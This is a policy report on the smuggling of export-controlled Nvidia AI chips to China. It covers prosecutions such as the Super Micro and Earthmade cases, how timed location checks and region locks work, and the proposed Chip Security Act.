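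BIS soon froze all shipments to the buyer, according to Quartz (2026), and had not lifted the freeze when prosecutors filed the indictment. The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it, adding labels and serial-number stickers and packing them into Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, write that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

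By then the servers in question were out of reach, so the staging could only protect past and future orders. Passing the inspection might have persuaded BIS to let Company-1 buy again, and would have kept investigators away from two years of earlier orders. Failing it would have put both at risk, which may explain why people already under suspicion staged it so elaborately.

The number of servers is uncertain. A reported figure of 2,107 appears neither in the Justice Department's announcement nor in the summary of the indictment that describes the holds and leases. It would also be too low for the whole scheme, since $2.5 billion spread over 2,107 servers is nearly $1.2 million each, while servers with eight B200s cost roughly $280,000 to $330,000 in the United States in mid-2025. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy between 7,600 and 8,900 servers, and the $510 million from spring 2025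 would buy between 1,500 and 1,800. The figure of 2,107 might therefore describe only part of the sales. An FBI official's phrase "hundreds of servers" also looks low for those sums.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, which it could not verify, identifying the company as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and Alibaba as one of the final customers. If the identification is right, the false destination was convincing, because a national AI project would plausibly need many servers. But the size of the orders should have raised doubts, because OBON had announced in May 2024 that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and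 says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the men deceived the company too, but the affair has still harmed it considerably. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that shareholders have sued, claiming that Super Micro hid how much it depended on illicit sales to China. The risk of similar harm gives other manufacturers a reason to check their customers, even without BIS fines.

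Sun, whom prosecutors accuse of preparing the replicas, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea makes the replica allegation much harder to dismiss, but it does not settle what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

### Earthmade: two declared destinations and one email

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of restricted servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that he and unnamed associates allegedly gave US manufacturers documents that falsely named customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore as the servers' final destination. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. Freight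 companies then took the servers on to China.

The indictment alleges that Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a packing list showing that the servers travelled from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate of Lui's allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

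It is unclear why the associate told the official this, but the email suggests that the group lied only to people who could stop the deal. The manufacturer had to be told that the servers were going to Malaysia before it would ship them. By the time of the email the servers had left, and the associate may have thought that a Malaysian official would not mind, or would not tell the Americans. If prosecutors are right, the admission was a mistake, because it is now evidence that the packing list showed only half of the journey.

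Earthmade's payments were harder to disguise than the servers' destination. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company has no obvious use for H100 servers, so a manufacturer that had asked where Earthmade's money came from would have had good reason to stop selling to it. But manufacturers don't see the payments their customers receive.

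Nobody is known to have inspected the sites in Malaysia or Singapore where the servers were supposed to be, and the charges involve no replicas or staged warehouses. If the allegations are true, false paperwork was enough to move $300 million of servers.

### Disguising the chip instead of the place

Some diverters also lie about what they are shipping. The clearest examples come from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that prosecutors in Houston made public in December 2025.

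Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a Texas company he had founded in 2014. It did nothing until October 2024, when it began ordering H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, of which it paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, and Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. The false location was therefore the United States, and the supplier had no foreign buyer to investigate.

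Hao Global used a vacant office suite and a fake address. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes US attorney Nicholas Ganjei as saying that the company had virtually no assets and that more than $50 million came from people and companies tied to China.

Hsu described the chips on the shipping papers as adapter cards, adapter modules or computer servers to get them out of the country. The first shipment flew to Singapore in November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China and that they prevented the export of roughly $100 million more. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty.

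Prosecutors charged two other men in related schemes. Fanyue Gong allegedly hired workers to replace the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do this in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

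In the Super Micro case, fake servers allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels so that inspectors would think the chips were still there. Gong's workers allegedly removed the labels from real chips so that officials would not ask about them. Disguising real chips is useful mainly in transit, because a customs officer who sees an unknown brand of adapter card has no reason to look for a licence. An auditor looking for a particular H100 would not accept a SANDKYAN card.

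Yuan's alleged instructions suggest that an inspector may also be complicit. Finding an inspector who will stay quiet is easier than building something that would fool an honest one. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case would have served a similar purpose.

Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of B300s to China. The B300 was only about a year old by then, so the alleged exports were recent. They came after US agents had arrested Hsu and seized the relabelled chips in New Jersey, though the people involved may not have known about either.

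*Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Singapore added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people in July 2026 and charged four companies. The investigation concerns servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. A fraud charge depends on the lie rather than the export, so declaring a false destination is risky even in a country whose own law does not forbid sending the chips to China.

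### Megaspeed

Megaspeed differs from these cases because it had not been charged with anything by December 2026, though it is under criminal investigation. In November 2026, BIS put the Singapore company on its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive US goods. BIS cited a risk of diversion but did not find that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and the company denies doing so. Alibaba objected to the listing of a unit called Apex.

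BIS can list a company and restrict its purchases if it thinks the company's chips might be diverted, but a smuggling conviction requires proof that particular chips were. The gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's reported imports and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites could support a suspicion, but it does not show where those chips are. They could be in storage, at sites Nvidia did not visit, with another lawful owner, or in China.

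Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions an inventory audit to account for all the restricted chips of one company, apparently Megaspeed. If an independent auditor found every chip, that would dispel the suspicion of smuggling. The replicas in the Super Micro case are a good reason to ask who picks the auditor and whether the servers are running.

An honest company in Megaspeed's position would have strong reason to want reliable location checks, because without them it could not quickly prove that its chips are where it says they are.

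### Where the criminal cases stand

The table gives the latest reported step in each case up to December 2026. Where it shows no guilty plea, the conduct described above is an allegation.

| Case | Defendants | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026, with sentencing due on 8 September 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Super Micro | Yih-Shyan Liaw | Pleaded not guilty, with trial set for 2 November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
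| Super Micro | Ruei-Tsang Chang | Fugitive as of October 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Earthmade | Greg Lui | Indicted on 29 September 2026, arrested and arraigned on 1 October | Tom's Hardware |
| Gatekeeper | Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty, with Hsu's sentencing set for 18 February 2026 | KEDT |
| Gatekeeper | Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Charged and in custody as of December 2025 | Covering Katy News |
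| Taiwan B300s | Nine people | Indicted in September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Singapore servers | Four people, four companies | New charges in July 2026 | Hsiao |

### Do diverters put in more effort when someone checks?

The Super Micro allegations suggest that diverters falsify more as checks become stricter. The defendants allegedly began by lying about who the customer was. When the compliance team held up shipments, they allegedly used false leases and a friendly auditor. They used replicas to deceive people who inspected in person, and for the government's inspection they allegedly added fresh labels and a man who misrepresented his job. Lui, who is not known to have faced an inspection, allegedly relied on paperwork.

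The sequence within the Super Micro case is better evidence than the comparison with Lui, because the same people faced stricter checks over time. Lui may have differed from the other defendants in many ways, such as his contacts or his appetite for risk. But the Super Micro scheme was also growing, and by December 2025 the defendants had far more past sales to hide than in 2024. They would therefore have had reason to spend more on deception even if the checks had stayed the same. The stricter checks and the scheme's growth probably both played a part.

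The replicas also show that deception can be worth a lot of money and work. Someone had to obtain thousands of them, rent space for them and move them around. A replica would have been worth buying if it kept the orders coming and cost only a small fraction of the profit on a real server.

This evidence comes from people who got caught, who are probably not typical. Investigators had an email about Lui's 27 servers and camera footage of Sun at work. More careful diverters leave less evidence, so the best forgeries may never appear in an indictment. US prosecutors can also pursue people who live in the United States more easily. All four defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* lived there, as did Lui, Hsu and Liaw. Chang, who lived in Taiwan, is still free. Brokers who never enter the United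 States probably account for a larger share of the trade than of the defendants.

Known cases are biased in the opposite direction for staged inspections, making them look more common than they are. BIS has so few officers in the region that most deliveries to South-East Asia probably never received a government visit, and a diverter doesn't need replicas if nobody visits. The typical undetected diverter may have only named a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. The Super Micro case attracts attention because it is so elaborate, but it does not show that warehouses full of fake servers are common.

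None of these cases involves a false signal from a chip. The diverters did not need one, because the people checking on them read documents, looked at boxes and stickers, and talked to whoever was in the warehouse, but are not known to have queried a chip for its location. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, describe how a holder might distort the timing of a chip's responses to make it seem nearer or farther away, but they cite no instance of anyone doing so.

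## Remote location checks and who gains by defeating them

A timed location check gets its evidence from the chip, so forged papers can't defeat it. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed the check, because a server that doesn't work can't answer a message. But the check only produces information, so whether anyone tries to defeat it depends on who gets into trouble when an answer is wrong or missing. That is usually a company that sold the chip or claimed to host it, and the user who has it in China may not care.

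### How the timing works

The verifier runs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. People in the industry often call this exchange a ping.

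Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. IAPS therefore gives the limit on the chip's distance as

maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds

The landmark times the round trip, so the one-way time is half of what it records. Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal over fibre needs about 13 milliseconds each way, so a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a Singapore landmark in under about 26 milliseconds. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in Shenzhen.

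A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path and any time the chip spends on signing also makes it look farther away. IAPS describes data that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far. By the formula, a 356-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two points on Earth are that far apart, so the chip could be anywhere.

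### Why "not in China" is easier to prove than an address

To show that a chip is outside China, the verifier needs only one fast enough response from the chip to one landmark. The cut-off time depends on the distance between the landmark and the nearest part of China, and the southern coast of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip times to a Singapore landmark, over fibre and at the speed of light in a vacuum.

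| Place | Distance from Singapore | Minimum over fibre | Minimum at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 10 ms |
| Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

With a cut-off of 20 milliseconds, a chip that is really in Kuala Lumpur can respond well within the limit, even if its traffic takes a long detour. A verifier worried about links faster than ordinary fibre can base the cut-off on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no holder can beat, and this lowers it to 13 milliseconds. The chip in Kuala Lumpur should still pass, but one in Bangkok would fail over fibre even on a perfectly straight route, so the verifier would need a landmark in or near Bangkok.

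Chips that are where their holders say they are could often fail the stricter test. After trying it on real network data, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases, though better-placed landmarks would help. It expects several landmarks to be enough for each of North America, Africa and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. In East Asia and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city and its surroundings.

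Proving an exact address is harder, because the verifier has to estimate the chip's actual distance rather than just an upper limit. That takes several landmarks and a good guess at how much of each delay comes from detours. IAPS cites research with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed, but gives a range of up to 1,000 km for timing methods in general. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An error of that size is small enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shenzhen, but too large to detect whether it may have moved to another company's building across town.

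A skilled holder could attack the timing, the chip's key or the landmarks, so a fast answer is strong evidence of the chip's location but not quite proof. Avellar and Grunewald still rate both timed checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, and they consider timed checks much less invasive. They suggest running timed checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

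### What a landmark network would cost

IAPS wrote in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes a higher estimate to the same institute, of 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system uses only a few landmark servers, which may be enough to show that chips are outside China.

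The verifier may be able to rent servers rather than build anything. According to Transformer, a demonstration with H100 chips used servers rented from Google's cloud. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network focused on countries where smuggling risk is high could be smaller.

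Even $12.5 million is only about what Shenzhen traders were asking for four B300 servers in November 2026. But these estimates seem to leave out the investigators needed to follow up suspicious results, and BIS is short of investigators.

### Who is hurt by a bad report

Suppose that the check only reports. The verifier learns roughly where the chip is, or learns nothing, and the chip keeps working at full speed either way. (A region lock, which would disable or slow the chip, changes the user's position completely.)

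An American exporter mainly fears liability. A report that places chips in Shenzhen is a warning sign, and an exporter that keeps selling to the same customer after receiving one can no longer plead ignorance. A large exporter has little reason to fake a location, but it may prefer that no check exist, so that it never receives such a report.

Manufacturers may stop selling to a reseller whose customers' chips keep turning up in the wrong country or never turn up at all. An honest reseller therefore has a reason to welcome a location check. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's location tool if promising to do so would help its customers get approved for chips. A dishonest reseller has a strong reason to defeat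 the check, because it too could lose its supply.

The declared data centre has said the chips are in its building, so it will have to explain a failed location check. BIS can put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from future chips and alarm its banks and customers. It may also have broken US law. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that a data-centre operator violates US rules if it knowingly buys chips that someone exported without a required licence, even if the chips were already abroad.

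The final user in China has the least to fear from a location check. If the chip keeps working, a report that places it in Shenzhen does the user almost no direct harm. Exceptions include large companies with business abroad and users who want more chips from the same supplier. But someone who bought a few servers from a trader they won't deal with again has little reason to care.

In a recent case, the consequences fell on people outside China. *Bloomberg* found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister pressed Nvidia to name its corporate customers. Nvidia's reported halt on server shipments to the region also cut off Malaysian companies that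 had never diverted anything.

The people who would gain most from a false location signal usually don't have the chip. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur can forge a lease without help, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen send convincing answers unless the chip's user cooperates. The user will want something in return, such as a lower price, and can stop cooperating at any time after delivery. The reseller would have to maintain this arrangement for as long as anyone checks the chip.

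How much the reseller would pay to keep location checks on its old chips from exposing it depends on the profit it expects from future orders. If it expects $10 million, it might spend up to that amount, but if it plans to close next month, it would spend nothing. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies in the smuggling trade disappear. Blacklisting such a company achieves little, so a report-only check has to work mainly by making manufacturers and distributors more careful about new customers with no track record.

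### Why a user may simply stay silent

IAPS describes a timed check as a way for chip owners to make location claims that others can verify, so it works only if the owner takes part. A user in China can decline to respond, which is much easier than sending a false location that stays plausible for years. Not responding is probably also safer for anyone within reach of US law, because a fabricated answer is evidence of intent, while a missing one may have an innocent explanation.

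Verifiers can still learn from chips that don't respond to location checks. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer has sold 1,000 chips, of which 50 have been diverted to China and never respond. Of the other 950, 95 are also silent at any given time for innocent reasons, so diverted chips make up only 50 of the 145 silent chips, or about a third. But the manufacturer can ask the declared data centres to bring their silent chips online. If 90 of the 95 undiverted chips come back online, diverted chips make up 50 of the remaining 55, or 91%.

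The letter goes to the declared data centre because the manufacturer doesn't know who is using the chips in China. The data centre then has to produce the chips, explain why it can't, or pay for a convincing false answer. The user saves effort by not responding to the location check, but leaves the intermediaries to deal with the letter. Silence has no consequences for anyone unless the verifier keeps a record of who bought each chip, sends the letters and insists on a reply.

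A very slow reply is nearly as uninformative as no reply. Mulligan points out that it leaves a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which regulators could treat as a warning sign. IAPS also suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual response time, because the chip may have moved, although a change of internet provider could also cause this.

A timed check gives no information until someone switches on the chip and connects it. Avellar and Grunewald say that it reveals little about where chips are during shipping and warehousing, which is when most smuggling happens. The warehouse story in the Super Micro case would also have explained any failure of the servers to respond to a check.

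A deadline for a chip's first response would limit how long such an excuse lasts, but a long deadline would still leave time to divert many chips. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly reached China in about three weeks. If customers had three months to connect new chips, a front company could receive several shipments of that size before the first response was overdue. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by holding each new order until the customer's previous chips had responded, but this would also delay honest customers, especially those still waiting for a building or a power connection.

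### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July, extended the deadline to one year.

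The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would require a "chip security mechanism" that enables "reliable verification" of whether a product has been illegally diverted. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings.

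If Commerce chose pings, a diverter would need a false signal or an excuse for not responding, but the methods from the Super Micro case might be enough to pass periodic audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with notice of an inspection can prepare for it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays reporting by MIT Technology Review that pings are the hardest option to evade and that CSET found them the cheapest.

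The August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would place the duty to report on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises the bill as introduced, they would have to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The final user in China would have no duty to report because they have no such authorisation. A smuggler who never applied for a licence might not have a duty either, but the manufacturer that supplied the smuggler could.

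According to Infobae, the bill would let the authorities find out where chips are, but not switch off the ones they find in the wrong place. It applies to chips that companies export or transfer after its requirement takes effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that may already be in China.

By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July it was due to go into the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By November the Senate version included it, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it (Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders then agreed to keep it in the final package. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they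 needed.

This account of the negotiations comes from unnamed people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the bill had changed little, but the final text was not yet public. Congress also still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests the choice between pings and audits survived. If the one-year deadline also survived and the bill becomes law in December, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

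### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it presented mainly as a way to track the power use, temperature and faults of its AI chips. Installation was optional, and the software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether the company would use this against smuggling.

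The software, Fleet Intelligence, is free and became generally available in May 2026. It can cryptographically verify a chip's identity and integrity every day or on demand, but only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor an older H100 or H200 but can't give the same proof that a reply came from that chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

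An opt-in tool mostly attracts companies with nothing to hide. A data centre in Johor whose chips are all on site can install it at no risk and may win customers' trust. A front company whose chips are in China will not install it, and doesn't need to fake a location as long as many honest companies also go without the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* similarly warned when the software came out that the opt-in design might limit its value against smugglers.

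If customers gain something by installing the tool, such as faster orders from the manufacturer, honest ones have a reason to opt in. As more of them do, those who refuse look more suspicious. Eventually, refusing could hurt a reseller nearly as much as a bad report. Installing the tool would then be barely voluntary, and a diverter would have a reason to defeat it.

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had until then been opt-in, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

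A front company that claims to be a neocloud now has to show Nvidia chips that it doesn't have. It could claim to be something else, such as a manufacturer or a university, since the announcement names only neoclouds. It might also ignore the requirement. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to customers who don't comply, but this would deter only those who want to buy more.

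### Objections and replies

The chip industry's most concrete objection is that location tracking might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics also argued that major chip redesigns take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months.

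It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for rough locations. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. But within three weeks Nvidia was promising to require location software from some of its customers. Such software is still "untested", to use the industry's word, against a holder who tries hard to defeat it.

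Critics concerned about privacy compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to give officials access to encrypted communications. Mulligan quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says that a timed check reveals nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip or exactly where it is. This answers the privacy objection well for a check that only times signed replies, but less well for a product like Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how hard the chips are working. A foreign government might reasonably not want an American company to know how busy its computers are. Nvidia publishes the code that runs on customers' machines so that customers can see what it collects.

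Critics object that a feature that lets outsiders check a chip may also help attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the requirement could weaken the systems that depend on these chips, including those of US allies. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* accepts optional software under the user's control but rejects built-in controls, which it says create single points of failure. Supporters reply that a timed check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that phones have had similar location functions for years. They are right about the backdoor, but new firmware can still contain mistakes, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be a tempting target for spies. The risk depends heavily on how Commerce and the manufacturers design the system,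 and the bill does not specify most of the design.

Industry groups also fear losing sales. Customers abroad might see a tracked chip as a tool of the US government and turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Nvidia had some reason to worry, since Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025 after American politicians proposed tracking. But *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies that back the bill "vehemently contest" the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. The bill's supporters expect it to make sales easier in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because officials would worry less about chips moving on to China.

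The supporters' argument has become stronger since November 2026. When the bill first appeared, the five-country licence rule did not exist, so tracking would only have added a burden for most Malaysian customers. Rudometkin complained to Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks faced a new layer of compliance. Those customers may now have to accept tracking to get any chips.

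Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is big enough to justify the effort. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the company called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Published estimates contradict this, with Epoch AI's median putting smuggled chips at about a third of China's AI computing power. Those estimates are very uncertain, and nobody can check them without knowing where the chips are. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling on the present scale. Even a check that diverters could often evade would give BIS a list of chips that don't respond and the names of the companies that are supposed to have them.

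## Avoiding remote shutdown and throttling

The user of a diverted chip has little reason to lie to a location check that only reports where the chip is, but a strong reason if the check can switch the chip off. So far this motive is hypothetical, because no company openly sells an AI chip that stops or slows down depending on its location. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) also states that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it remotely disabled customers' chips over an export violation. But researchers have described several ways to build such a control, and one member of Congress wants to require a version of it.

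### How location could control a chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a region lock. In one, an outside authority locates the chip and acts on the result. In the other, the chip determines its own location and restricts itself. The second is easy to deceive if it depends on satellite navigation. IAPS warns that a holder could give the chip a false signal and regulators would have no way of knowing.

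Printer makers already use region locks, such as the ink cartridges IAPS mentions that work only in printers from the same region. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't disable anything, so it is not a region lock. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* relays a report that the software doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

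An operating licence would be a digital code that lets a chip do a certain amount of work, much like credit on a prepaid phone. It is separate from the export licence that BIS issues. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter inside the chip that counts units such as clock cycles, the basic steps of the chip's operation. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until the operator loads a new licence. The provider signs each licence with a secret key and the chip checks the signature, so operators can't write their own. Each licence also names one chip and carries a number, which prevents the operator from copying it to other chips or using it twice.

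Such a licence becomes a location control if the provider renews it only for chips that pass a location check. A diverted chip would stop working when its current licence ran out. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain chip functions through a similar system, Intel On Demand, but it uses the system to charge for features, not to enforce export controls.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than the bill. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned to propose rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. Infobae reports that he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. According to Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת* (2026), a chip would have to verify that it had an active licence before running.

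A milder control would slow the connections between chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so slow connections make them much less useful for training but matter far less for a job that fits on one chip. IAPS suggests that regulators could slow a suspicious chip's connections until its owner showed that the work was legitimate. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the data that chips send each other and issuing keys only for a permitted number of chips. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the rest of the server, but they think encrypting its direct links to other chips would probably require more hardware. Nobody is known to sell a chip whose connections slow down when it moves to a forbidden country.

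In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga drafted a rule that would reward manufacturers for building such controls. Companies in less trusted countries could import more chips without a licence if the chips had approved security features. One option was to throttle chips that had been moved, for example "by revoking an operating license and bottlenecking interconnect bandwidth". The draft would have accepted location checks from 60 days after publication but throttling only from ten months after, which suggests Burga expected throttling to take longer to build. BIS never enforced the system of country tiers that the draft would have amended.

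### What a lock does to the motives

Suppose a user expects to gain V from a chip over the rest of its working life. If a check only reports the chip's location, the user keeps all of V, even if the verifier learns that the chip is in Shenzhen. If a lock would cut off the chip with probability q unless the user did something about it, a user who does nothing keeps (1 − q)V on average. A false location that always got past the lock would therefore be worth up to qV to the user.

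A buyer who can't defeat the lock will pay a smuggler at most (1 − q)V. The lock therefore makes smuggling less profitable, but it gives anyone who already has a diverted chip more reason to spoof its location.

The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States was $7.19 after the November 2026 rule. At that rate, a server with eight B300s would bring in about $504,000 a year if someone rented it every hour. If the server has three years of useful life left, the rent doesn't change, and the holder keeps 60% of the maximum after idle hours, electricity and other costs, V is about $900,000. This may be too high, because rents usually fall as newer chips appear. But Chinese users may value the server at much more than $900,000, since traders in Shenzhen were asking about $3 million for one. The table uses both $900,000 and $3 million.

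| Value of the server, V | Chance that the lock works, q | Value of a false location, qV | Most a buyer would pay, (1 − q)V |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | 30% | $270,000 | $630,000 |
| $900,000 | 80% | $720,000 | $180,000 |
| $3 million | 30% | $900,000 | $2.1 million |
| $3 million | 80% | $2.4 million | $600,000 |
| $3 million | 95% | $2.85 million | $150,000 |

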